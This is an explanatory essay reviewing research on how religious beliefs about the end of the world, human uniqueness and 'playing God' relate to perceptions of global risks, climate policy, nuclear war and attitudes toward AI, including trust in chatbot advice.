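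Few people seem to welcome the end of the world outright. When YouGov asked people how thinking about it made them feel, 9% chose "excited", 17% "scared" and 22% both equally. The other 52% felt neither.

### Five beliefs about the end of the world

The most detailed test of whether these beliefs matter is Billet, White and colleagues' *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026). The psychologists first ran six pilot studies, with 2,079 participants in the United States and Canada, to develop a questionnaire. It has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and measures five beliefs separately:

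- closeness, or how soon the end will come;
- human causation, or whether human actions will bring it about;
- divine causation, or whether God or another supernatural power will;
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over it;
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

The main study followed in mid-2025, with 1,409 American adults. Billet and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants (members of older and generally more liberal churches), evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

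After answering the questionnaire, each participant read about one of five types of global risk, which the researchers assigned at random. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives examples of each:

- economic, such as a debt crisis;
- environmental, such as natural disasters;
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war;
- societal, such as a pandemic;
- technological, such as AI and disinformation.

Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how far they could tolerate its effects, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Random assignment made the people who judged nuclear war similar, on average, to those who judged pandemics. Believers and non-believers could still differ in other ways, so the study can show which beliefs go with which responses but not whether the beliefs cause them.

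Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of participants overall agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. That is twice YouGov's figure, probably because Billet and colleagues allowed for any kind of ending, while YouGov asked about the one in Revelation. The researchers also recruited their sample for religious variety, which may have contributed to the difference.

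Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelicals and Muslims scored highest on divine causation and were the most likely to think that the end would turn out well. People with no religion scored very low on both and thought the end was further off. The groups were much alike on human causation, however, and Billet said that the religious and the non-religious agreed that humans play an important role in the fate of the species.

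This is good evidence against the idea that religious people cannot imagine humans ending the world. The questionnaire measured divine and human causation separately, so participants could score high on both. However, they may have understood human causation differently. An atheist may have been thinking of missiles, and a Pentecostal of sins that provoke God's judgment.

### Which beliefs went with support for action

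Petrova covers most of the results below. StudyFinds and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from Billet's university, add those for personal control.

| Belief | Responses that went with it |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Higher perceived risk and, in some accounts of the study, more support for extreme action |
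| A divine power will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |
| It will turn out well | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |

In the first result, people who expected the end soonest were more willing to act than others. This counts against the idea that people generally stop caring about prevention because they think time is running out. Billet thinks these believers care deeply about the future, but that the details of their beliefs shape what they want to do about it.

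The results for belief in divine causation are consistent with believers thinking that prevention is useless, and also with their thinking that it defies God. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Evidence that prevention has worked before might persuade someone who thinks it is useless, but someone who thinks it defies God would need a theological argument and might object even more to prevention that succeeds.

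People who thought the end would turn out well supported extreme action to stop it more than others did, which the researchers said puzzled them. The pattern held after controlling for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. If welcoming the end were a common reason not to prevent it, these people should have been the least interested in stopping it.

Billet told DW that people who think their actions matter and expect a utopia after the end of the world can bear threats that distress others, which may explain their greater tolerance of risk. In five studies reported by PsyPost, the psychologist Uri Lifshin and colleagues found that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. But accepting such a scenario may only mean finding it less frightening, and a calm person can still want to prevent a disaster.

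Nonbelievers can also feel that they have no control. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much various groups could do to reduce the risk of human extinction. The average rating was 5.78 for governments and only 3.04 for typical citizens.

Believers also hold several of these beliefs at once, so it is risky to use the table to make predictions about religious groups. Evangelicals scored higher than other Christians on both closeness and divine causation. Closeness was associated with more support for action and divine causation with less, so the two could cancel out in a comparison of evangelicals with atheists.

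StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end times explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These are large shares for a survey of attitudes. StudyFinds compares them with political conservatism, which explained less than 6% of the variation in beliefs about the end times. Because that figure does not measure responses to risk, it does not show that politics matters less to those responses than beliefs about the end times do.

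### What counted as extreme action

UC Irvine's press release describes believers in divine causation as less likely to support "preventive measures", but the study measured support for only three extreme actions. According to Felton, these were spending 10% of US GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Ten percent of GDP is about $3 trillion a year, roughly three times US defence spending.

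Ruth, the imagined believer who expects God to end the world but wants strict laws for AI companies, would presumably reject all three. She would get the lowest score for support, and so would a man who thinks AI is harmless and governments should leave it alone. Low support for extreme action may therefore reflect respect for the constitution or dislike of public spending as easily as indifference to danger. Some believers may also oppose such action for religious reasons. A Christian who expects a tyrant to rule the nations shortly before the end, as in Revelation 13, could well see martial law as part of the threat.

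The same problem affects the findings that seem to favour believers. Neiheisel and Djupe report that apocalyptic belief is associated with a range of anti-democratic attitudes. Some people who thought the end was near may have supported overthrowing the government because they wanted to do so anyway, with the global risk as a pretext. This might also help explain the puzzle about people who expect a good ending, since someone who thinks a better world will follow the destruction of this one has less to fear from a revolution. The researchers' controls make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because a person can want a revolution without being a fundamentalist or a conspiracy theorist.

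A better test for AI would ask about measures that governments might actually take, such as compulsory safety testing or a limit on the computing power companies can use to train a system. A believer's rejection of martial law does not show how they would answer those questions.

There is even less evidence on technology. The 1,409 participants were divided among five types of risk, so only about 280 judged the technological one. If they were spread evenly over the six religious groups, each group had about 47 members, giving percentages a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The category also included disinformation, which can alarm people who don't believe AI might kill anyone. Belief in divine causation may matter less for AI than for a debt crisis, or it may matter more, especially to people who have heard sermons linking AI to Revelation. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no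 longer fringe* reports that the researchers tested the link between beliefs and responses only in the United States, although Canadians imagine the end in similar ways.

### Expecting the end without expecting extinction

An older survey appears to contradict the finding that religious people think the end is closer. *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) surveyed almost 600 people online, 45% of whom believed that humans would become extinct. In a logistic regression that held the other variables in the model constant, secular respondents were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction.

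Both findings can be true, because many believers see the end of the world and human extinction as different events. A Protestant may expect Christ to return next year and humans to live forever afterwards. A secular biologist may think that the world is in no danger this century but that humans will eventually go extinct, as other species have.

Tonn's secular respondents were not necessarily alarmed about extinction. Many of those who expected it thought it could come within 500 to 1,000 years, and others thought it was 5,000 or more years away. People who felt that humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect extinction. Tonn's survey is therefore some evidence that Protestants find extinction harder to believe in, but not that secular people would do more to prevent it.

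*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) comes closer to measuring willingness to act. It reports an early 2013 survey of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, 24% of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would be wiped out within 100 years. This group was much more inclined to see the world in religious terms. In it, 58% agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil in the world", compared with 29% of other respondents, and 47% wanted a return to traditional religious teachings, compared with 31%.

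Their support for change was about the same, with 77% agreeing that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, compared with 78% of the others. That statement is vague and easy to endorse, so agreeing with it is little evidence that someone would accept higher taxes or a ban on some profitable technology. But 60% of the people who thought extinction likely also agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love", compared with 44% of the rest. Pessimism seems to make people focus on their own families, whether or not it comes from religion.

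### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons were the first technology that plainly could have destroyed civilisation, and many American Christians already expected such a disaster in the end times. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which sold millions of copies, matched biblical prophecies to a coming nuclear war. In 1984 Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *Foreign Affairs* that 39% of Americans connected the Bible's predictions of destruction by fire with nuclear war. These people believed that human technology could bring catastrophe, but the figure does not show whether they wanted to prevent it.

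In *Blessed Assurance* (1986), the novelist A. G. Mojtabai found some evidence of resignation in Amarillo, Texas, near the Pantex plant where the United States assembled its nuclear weapons. She described churchgoers who expected God to take them to heaven before the worst happened. However, the effect of belief is hard to test in Amarillo because the plant was also a major employer. The city's Catholic bishop, Leroy Matthiesen, drew the opposite conclusion from his faith and in 1981 urged Pantex workers to consider leaving their jobs.

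Two years later the US Catholic bishops approved a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9. They warned that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power to come close to destroying God's creation. They opposed any first use of nuclear weapons, called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new ones, and accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. The letter's subtitle, *God's Promise and Our Response*, reflects the view that trusting God goes together with human effort.

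The bishops show that a religious institution can believe in providence and still act. They are weaker evidence that belief in a near end is compatible with action, because that belief has never been as influential among Catholics as among evangelicals. Only 27% of Catholics in Pew's 2022 survey thought they were living in the end times.

The evangelicals Jerry Falwell, who founded the conservative group Moral Majority, and Billy Graham both preached that Christ would soon return. In 1979, Graham called for the superpowers to destroy all their nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, Falwell campaigned against a freeze on nuclear weapons, arguing that America needed military strength. Their shared belief about the end times cannot explain why they disagreed.

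President Ronald Reagan was also interested in Armageddon, the final battle in Revelation. When a journalist asked him about it in the last debate of the 1984 election, he replied that nobody knew whether it was a thousand years away or the day after tomorrow, and that he had never said the country must plan according to it. He built up America's nuclear forces, but in 1987 he signed the treaty that eliminated an entire class of missiles.

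### Climate change

Most quantitative research on end-times belief and prevention concerns climate change. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) asked why so few Americans supported government action on global warming. They proposed that people differ in their "sociotropic time horizons", meaning how far ahead they look when they think about society's interests rather than their own. They reasoned that someone who expects history to end has less reason to make sacrifices for a distant future. As they predicted, believers in Christian end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies to curb global warming.

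In *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, on the blog Religion & Liberty Online, a Christian critic of the study called it absurd to conclude that people who believe in Christ's return probably do not care about the deaths of future generations. That caricatures the study, because Barker and Bearce compared average support for policies and did not claim that believers are heartless.

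A better objection is that belief in the Second Coming shortens people's time horizons only if they expect Christ to return soon, and many believers have no idea when he will. Barker and Bearce wrote that 76% of Republicans in their 2006 sample professed a belief in the Second Coming, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action* (2013). A belief that common among Republicans may also have been partly a sign of being one.

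Other polls suggest that many believers see no contradiction between prophecy and climate science. In *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, the religion scholar Robin Globus Veldman (2019) mentions a 2011 survey in which 67% of white evangelicals took the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the end times and 52% took it as evidence of climate change. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% gave both answers. Nature World News (2013) reported that in a later poll by the Public Religion Research Institute, 75% of non-white Protestants saw recent disasters both as signs of the end times and as a result of climate change.

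Belief that God is in control may matter more than belief that the end is near. Saunders and colleagues cite an American study in which people who believed in a God who intervenes in the world were less concerned about the climate and saw less need for urgent policy. They also describe people on low-lying Pacific islands who refuse to move because they trust God to protect them. The evidence on end-times belief is more mixed. In one study they cite, young evangelical students thought of the apocalypse as renewal rather than destruction, and generally held pro-environmental views. Billet and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since support for action was lower among people who believed God would cause the end, but not among those who believed it was near.

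### How much of the climate gap is politics

*How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reports on the largest of these surveys, in which Pew Research Center questioned 10,156 American adults in April 2022. According to Good Faith Media's *Political Affiliation More Influential Than Religion on Environmental Views* (2022), 92% of highly religious respondents agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth, but only 42% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem. The 42% was the lowest share among the three levels of religious commitment that Pew compared.

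Pew concluded that Americans' views on the climate depend mainly on their party, not their religion (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022). Highly religious Americans lean Republican, and Republicans of all kinds are less likely to think that humans are warming the planet. Pew also considered whether people were unconcerned because they believed that the end times were near or that God controls the climate, but these explanations were less prominent, according to Word&Way's *Poll*.

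Political party can produce most of a religious gap in worry about the climate. For example, an invented town has 1,000 highly religious residents and 1,000 less religious ones. The percentages give the share of each group that is worried.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly religious | 25% of 700 people | 75% of 300 people | 40% |
| Less religious | 30% of 300 people | 80% of 700 people | 65% |

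The overall gap between the two religious levels is 65 − 40 = 25 points, but the gap within each party is only 5 points. The other 20 points arise because most of the highly religious residents are Republicans and most of the less religious ones are Democrats. Someone who saw only the last column might attribute to religion a difference that is mostly associated with party.

But religion may also account for some of the 20 points. Veldman told Grist that being evangelical and being politically conservative are too interconnected for anyone to separate them and say that the politics has nothing to do with religion. If so, religion could account for as many as 25 points of the gap in the invented town. This does not support the theory that end-times belief makes people passive, however, because a pastor can influence a congregation's views on the climate by persuading it to vote Republican,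 without mentioning Armageddon.

Saunders and colleagues found a similar balance across 28 countries. After controlling for politics, age, education and income, they found that people who attended services more than once a month rated the danger of climate change to their own country 0.27 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who never attended. The difference between people on the left or far left and people on the right or far right was three times as large, at 0.81 points. The effect of attendance varied by country and was among the strongest in the United States and Australia, so anyone who generalises from American polls is likely to overestimate how much religion matters elsewhere.

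### Whether the climate pattern applies to AI

YouGov's poll offers a rough way to separate end-times belief from party. Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to believe that the end foretold in Revelation will happen at some point (68% to 34%), and more than twice as likely to expect it in their lifetime (21% to 9%). If such beliefs made it hard to imagine human-caused extinction, Republicans should have been less likely to name any human cause. YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes:

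| Likely cause of human extinction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 53% | 50% |
| Climate change | 59% | 11% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 9% |
| A religious apocalypse | 11% | 20% |

The parties differed greatly on climate change but hardly at all on nuclear war. One would expect this if the climate gap came from political argument about the climate rather than from a general belief that humans cannot destroy themselves. The comparison is limited because it treats everyone in a party alike, and YouGov did not publish these answers broken down by belief in Revelation. The question also asked which causes were *most* likely, not which were possible.

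In September 2025, responses about AI looked more like those about nuclear war than those about climate change, though far fewer people in either party chose AI. Independents were the most likely to choose it, at 17%. If one party came to see warnings about AI as its opponents' cause, as happened with climate change, churchgoers in that party might worry less about AI without changing their beliefs about God.

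## How belief in human uniqueness and unease about playing God shape attitudes to AI

Believers may also judge AI by what they think human beings are, whatever they expect to happen at the end of the world. Those who think only humans have souls may consider a machine cleverer than any human impossible, and so see nothing to fear. Others, who think only God should make minds, may believe such a machine is possible and expect its makers to bring disaster on themselves.

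### Turing's theological objection

The best-known statement of the idea that souls rule out thinking machines comes from a man who rejected it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing answered nine objections to the view that machines could think. The first, which he called the theological objection, runs:

1. Thinking is a function of the immortal soul.
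2. God has given a soul to every man and woman, but not to any animal or machine.
3. So no animal or machine can think.

Turing accepted none of this but answered it in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power. God cannot make one equal two, but he could presumably give an elephant a soul, and he might do so once elephants had brains good enough to use one. Turing thought the same could be true of a machine. He also answered the worry about playing God by arguing that engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have a child. Both would only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates."

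This reply shows that God could give a machine a soul, but the objector can still say that he has chosen not to. Turing admitted that people would find the machine harder to accept than the elephant. The comparison with parents also has a gap, because in Genesis God tells humans to have children but never to build minds.

Even if a theological objection showed that machines cannot think, it would not show that AI is safe, because a machine might overpower us without thinking. The computer Deep Blue did not need a soul to beat the world chess champion in 1997. Similarly, a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend can do harm without being conscious. Believers who reserve the word "thinking" for creatures with souls can call what the machine does "calculation" and still be afraid of it.

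Many people may think that an AI that cannot feel would also be limited in what it can do. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the researchers said this about any ability on the list. Someone who shares the public's view, and also thinks AI can never feel because it has no soul, should conclude that AI will never do these things. But few people seem certain that AI will never have subjective experience. The public's median estimate of the chance of this was 25%, compared with 10% among the researchers.

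Belief in souls is also too common to be stopping most people from worrying about AI. In Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey of American religion, 86% of adults said that people have a soul or spirit. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 47% of Americans (86 + 61 − 100) believe in souls and also think AI could threaten humanity's future.

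Turing suspected that some people deny that machines could think because the prospect frightens them. The second objection he considered, "heads in the sand", holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot exist. He thought the theological objection owed its popularity to the same feeling, because people like to believe that humans are necessarily superior to the rest of creation and so in no danger of losing their position. He had no data to support this, but if he was right, some people who call superhuman AI impossible are afraid of it, and a convincing demonstration might alarm them more than anyone else.

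### Unique abilities and unique worth

Jews and Christians usually express human uniqueness through the teaching that God made humans, unlike other creatures, in his own image. Theologians disagree about whether this likeness lies in reason, in the task of ruling the Earth on God's behalf, or in humans' relationships with God and one another. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who trained as a computer scientist, compared these three main views in *In Our Image* (2002).

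Different views of what it means to be made in God's image have different implications for AI. A machine that reasoned better than people would trouble someone who thinks the image is reason, who might prefer to deny that such a machine could exist. It would matter much less to someone who thinks the image lies in relationships. Someone who thinks God appointed humans to govern the Earth has a specifically religious reason to dread a superintelligence taking over that role.

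The teaching is also a claim about human worth. *God, Humanity and AI*, an article on a Seventh-day Adventist Church website, uses it to criticise the companies trying to build AI that matches or surpasses people. The article traces their ambition to transhumanism, a worldview that gives human nature no special status and favours using technology to improve on it. "If we reject imago Dei, why prioritise humans at all?" it asks, using the Latin for "image of God". On this argument, believers have more reason than other people to object if machines displace humanity.

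So the same belief could make one person think superhuman AI impossible and another think it monstrous, and in a survey the two effects could cancel out.

One result counts against the idea that religion generally makes machine minds hard to imagine. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026), Zheng, Law and colleagues measured how humanlike 347 Americans considered AI chatbots. Regular worshippers saw chatbots as slightly more humanlike than other people did, and the difference remained after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics. The opposite would be expected if regular worshippers thought only humans could have minds. Zheng and colleagues suggest that religion may accustom people to the idea of minds without bodies, such as God's.

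### What people mean by playing God

The complaint that scientists are playing God can express several claims. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, an article about deliberately altering the climate, quotes Laura Hartman's version, in which certain tasks belong to God, so humans who take them on do wrong, and bad consequences will probably follow. Only the claim about consequences concerns risk. A person can accept the others and think that building a superintelligence would be wrong but safe. An atheist can accept only the claim about consequences, and use "playing God" to mean that people are meddling with something they do not understand.

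Atheists also use the phrase "playing God". *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* cites earlier work which found that secular critics of synthetic biology were more likely than theologians to make this accusation. Religious people are often more critical of the field, but they don't necessarily object to it in these terms.

The most thorough study of unease about playing God is *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, by the psychologists Waytz and Young (2019). Participants rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and their average rating is their aversion score. One statement is "playing God is morally wrong". Others are that some situations are best left to a higher power and that some matters are beyond human influence.

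Waytz and Young first tested whether people condemn the practices they associate with playing God. They asked 82 Americans how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and asked another 82 how morally acceptable each procedure was. Because the groups were separate, nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. Procedures that the first group rated higher for playing God tended to be rated less acceptable by the second. The correlation was −0.50, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

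In their next study, 365 people rated both things for four technologies:

| Technology | Correlation between "playing God" and moral acceptability |
|---|---|
| Genetically modified food | −0.45 |
| Childhood vaccines | −0.43 |
| Drones that fire missiles autonomously | −0.25 |
| Technologies and fuels that warm the climate | −0.17 |

The drones are the closest of these technologies to AI, and they fall in the lower half of the table. Accusations of playing God evidently don't reflect how dangerous a technology is, since vaccines, which save lives, have one of the strongest correlations and fossil fuels, which do global damage, have the weakest.

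An experiment with 494 people supports the same point more directly. Participants read about an established medical procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. They thought the safer new procedure involved more playing God (3.36 compared with 3.09, on a scale from 1 to 7) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 compared with 5.26). In a later study, novelty had no such effect on judgements about ways of sentencing drug offenders, which people already see as a matter for humans to decide.

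Aversion to playing God could therefore lead people to support a ban on AI even if they don't think a catastrophe is likely. The aversion might also fade for reasons unrelated to safety. In their last experiment, Waytz and Young asked some participants to write about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, and others to write about cooking a meal. Those who wrote about playing God then rated the 19 procedures as more acceptable, at about 4.05 compared with 3.82. Waytz and Young think the exercise made playing God seem less novel. They excluded people who could not think of an example, which removed many more from the playing-God groups than from the cooking group, but they checked this imbalance and concluded that it did not explain the result. If familiarity does weaken the aversion, people who talk to a chatbot every day may stop objecting to AI on these grounds while the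 systems become more powerful.

The aversion is also selective about institutions. In a study of 304 people, those more averse to playing God wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, but more to the Department of Defense. Political and religious differences partly accounted for the defence result. Even so, it suggests that someone can object to scientists playing God and still want the military to have the technology scientists develop.

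Waytz and Young argue that aversion to playing God is not simply religiosity. Some of their studies found no association between the two. Where one appeared, it was usually positive, but religiosity did not explain why people with the aversion condemned new technology. They suggest that religion can either strengthen or weaken the aversion. Many Christians and Jews think humans should respect God's authority as the only creator, but Lutherans, for example, learn that they carry out God's will through their own actions. Turing similarly described parents as instruments of God's will, who provide homes for the souls God creates.

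### Evidence that religious people fear AI more

*God or the Machine?* (2026) tests most directly whether these beliefs explain fear of AI. Its first study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and found that more religious people felt more anxiety about AI. The second surveyed 411 religious Americans, with more refined measures of religiosity, and found that the more religious among them had more negative attitudes to AI, which it measured by how far they saw AI as a threat. This second study also tested three possible mediators:

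- moral progressivism, or how liberal people are on moral questions;
- belief that God created humans in his image;
- aversion to playing God.

The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may explain the link. Aversion to playing God is clearly one of those moral attitudes, and moral progressivism is probably part of social identity, since it marks which side of America's cultural divide a person is on. The paper's summary of its results does not name the belief that humans are made in God's image as an explanation. This may be because the belief makes some people dismiss AI and others fear it, or because people seldom think about the doctrine when they think about computers.

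These results are limited as evidence about AI risk for three reasons. Anxiety about AI can include fear of losing a job, so the Chilean result may not concern catastrophe. The American study compared more religious people with less religious ones and left out atheists. Finally, a statistically significant link can be very weak. At the usual 5% level, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough for significance in a sample of 1,021, and about 0.10 is enough in a sample of 411.

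The mediation analysis has a further weakness if it relied on statements like Waytz and Young's, several of which mention God or a higher power. Someone who agrees that "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans" has given a religious answer as well as a moral one, so religiosity will tend to correlate with high aversion scores partly because the two measures overlap. A better test would use statements an atheist could agree with, such as that nobody should create a new kind of mind.

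A Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 American adults in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, found that 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, compared with 24% of other Christians. Some of the difference could be political, because 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw a threat, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. But politics probably cannot account for all of it. If 75% of the evangelicals and 50% of the other Christians had voted for Trump, the 10-point gap between the two candidates' voters would produce a gap of only 2.5 points (25% × 10) between the religious groups. This comparison is rough because the political figures count everyone who agreed, while the religious figures count only those who agreed strongly.

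People may want to restrict AI for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe. Dreksler and colleagues found that 66% of the public wanted governments to immediately regulate AI with subjective experience, while 31% favoured a ban and 41% opposed one. These figures are for the public as a whole, as the researchers included religiosity in exploratory analyses but do not discuss the results in their main paper.

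It is unclear what the supporters of regulation feared. Most of the public (59%) thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, but Dreksler and colleagues could not separate concern about harm to humans from concern about harm to the AI or from broader moral attitudes. A believer might want to ban a machine that can feel because they think only God should create feeling creatures, but not object to a superintelligence without feelings. This religious objection would be a poor basis for policy on AI risk, since a system without feelings could be just as dangerous.

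### Muslims, Buddhists and Europeans

Waytz and Young did not compare religions, and they left open whether their findings hold outside Christianity and Judaism. On a strict reading, the Islamic doctrine of *tawhid*, the oneness of God, forbids people to take on God's role. Sufis, who follow Islam's mystical tradition, may nevertheless take on divine traits so that God can act through them. Some scholars think cloning is less troubling to Hindus and Buddhists because it fits with reincarnation.

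*My Boss the Computer* (2021) offers some evidence from a survey of students, though about a different kind of AI, the kind used in human resources. Muslim students were the most likely to have a negative attitude to it and Buddhist students the least likely. Within both religions, more religious students seemed to be more anxious, but very religious Christians were, if anything, slightly more positive than other Christians.

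The estimates are uncertain. The Bayesian analysis gave a range of plausible values for each effect, with a probability for each value. For religiosity among Muslim students, the range centred on −0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the range was roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 91% chance that religiosity really went with a more negative attitude. For Buddhists, the figures were −0.15 and 0.19, which give about a 79% chance. These results justify a larger study, but they are weak support for a general claim about Muslims or Buddhists. Students may also dread a computerised manager without having any opinion about human extinction.

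In Poland, Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians felt moderate emotions about AI, slightly more of them positive than negative. Non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings. This result does not fit the pattern in *God or the Machine?*, where religion was associated with hostility to AI. If non-believers include both the most enthusiastic people and the most frightened, comparing averages could make them look much like Christians.

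National comparisons are also evidence against a simple rule that religion produces fear of AI. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* reports an Ipsos survey in which 80% of people in Indonesia, one of the world's most religious countries, thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries also differ in income, age and experience of technology, so we can infer little from this about how religious Indonesians compare with less religious ones.

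### Worry about the faith

Several Christian organisations have polled people on whether AI will be good for religion, which is a different question from whether it might cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Barna, an American firm that studies Christianity, found that about one in five American Christians thought AI was good for the Christian church, while about half disagreed. Lifeway Research, part of a Southern Baptist publisher, found that about three in five Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The American Bible Society found that about two-thirds of Americans did not think AI could improve their spiritual practices.

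None of these answers shows what people think about AI risk. A churchgoer may worry about sermons written by chatbots but think the danger to humanity is science fiction, or may be happy for the pastor to use AI but worry about engineered plagues. The Lifeway result is therefore not evidence that Protestants fear an AI catastrophe, and low interest in AI prayer apps is not evidence that believers dismiss the technology.

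Believers have some grounds for worrying that AI could weaken their faith. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, a set of studies that link robots and AI to falling religiosity, includes an experiment with 1,400 people of varied beliefs. Some read about three advances in AI and others about three scientific advances in similar fields, such as medicine and agriculture. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about science. In its review of American attitudes to AI, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) quotes one proposed explanation, that automation seems to let humans break the laws of nature and gives them "superhuman" abilities. People may pray less if machines can provide what they used to pray for.

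The experiment measured a drop in conviction soon after reading, which does not show a lasting loss of faith. The finding still makes surveys harder to interpret, because some less religious respondents who are comfortable with AI may be people whose faith it had already weakened.

### Religious people's openness to AI advice

Other research finds that religious people are more willing than others to listen to AI. Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes eight experiments by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright, who study consumer behaviour. They randomly assigned half of the participants to think about God. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dentist's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers then tested how willing people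 were to accept recommendations from AI rather than humans for things such as films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners.

Thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, but it did not make them prefer AI. Cutright said that people's initial, fairly strong preference for human advice moved closer to 50/50 in many situations. She and Karataş also found that religious people were generally more open to AI recommendations than non-religious people. Cutright's explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small and aware that humans make mistakes, so they see less reason to favour human advisers.

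These experiments are better evidence of causation than any of the surveys, but they tested only the effect of briefly reminding people of God, and many psychological findings about such subtle cues have failed to replicate. The choices were also minor, since the worst outcome was a bad film or an unsuitable investment.

Zheng and colleagues found that Americans who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from AI chatbots more often, although one might expect believers to be most resistant to AI on moral questions. They surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and another 347 that September, measuring each behaviour on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation between religious behaviour and seeking advice from AI was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. With controls for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious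 behaviour was associated with 0.30 points more advice-seeking in both surveys. Someone who prayed and attended services every day would therefore score about 1.8 points higher (6 × 0.30) than someone who never did either.

Zheng and colleagues then tested what might explain the link. One mediator was how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI. Another was whether they regarded chatbots as trusted authorities on morality. In the March survey, the calculation for general advice-seeking was:

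0.256 (effect of religious behaviour on general advice-seeking) × 0.882 (effect of general advice-seeking on asking AI) = 0.226

The same calculation for AI's authority gave 0.067. Hardly any of the overall relationship of about 0.32 remained. General advice-seeking was also the larger mediator in September, at 0.162 compared with 0.081 for AI's authority. Open-mindedness, deference to authority and seeing chatbots as humanlike added nothing reliable once these two mediators were in the model.

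So religious people consulted AI more mainly because they consulted everyone more. The evidence that they place special trust in AI is weaker, because in the September survey religious behaviour no longer reliably predicted belief in AI's moral authority after the demographic controls. Part of the main result may also come from how people answer questionnaires. Some people choose high numbers on any question about frequency, so they would appear to pray, ask friends and ask chatbots more often.

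Both samples came from the United States and were mostly Christian, with only four Muslims in each. Barna's polling is consistent with the results, however. In 2025 it found that about three in ten American adults thought spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's, and that practising Christians were slightly more likely than others to think so.

### How people can trust a chatbot and fear AI

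A believer can seek advice from AI and also fear it without contradiction, because the two attitudes concern different things. Many people likewise take antibiotics and want strict controls on laboratories that modify germs. Ruth, the imagined believer from earlier, might ask her sister, her pastor and then a chatbot whether to lend her brother money. Here she is judging whether today's system gives sensible answers to a question she understands. When she says that companies should not build a superintelligence, she is judging a system that does not yet exist and the people who want to build it.

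Cutright's explanation for her results could account for both attitudes. If thinking about God reminds Ruth that humans are fallible, she has less reason to prefer her sister's advice to a chatbot's, and less reason to believe that engineers can control a machine smarter than they are. Karataş and Cutright did not test the second effect, but an experiment could easily do so by adding a question on AI risk after the reminder of God.

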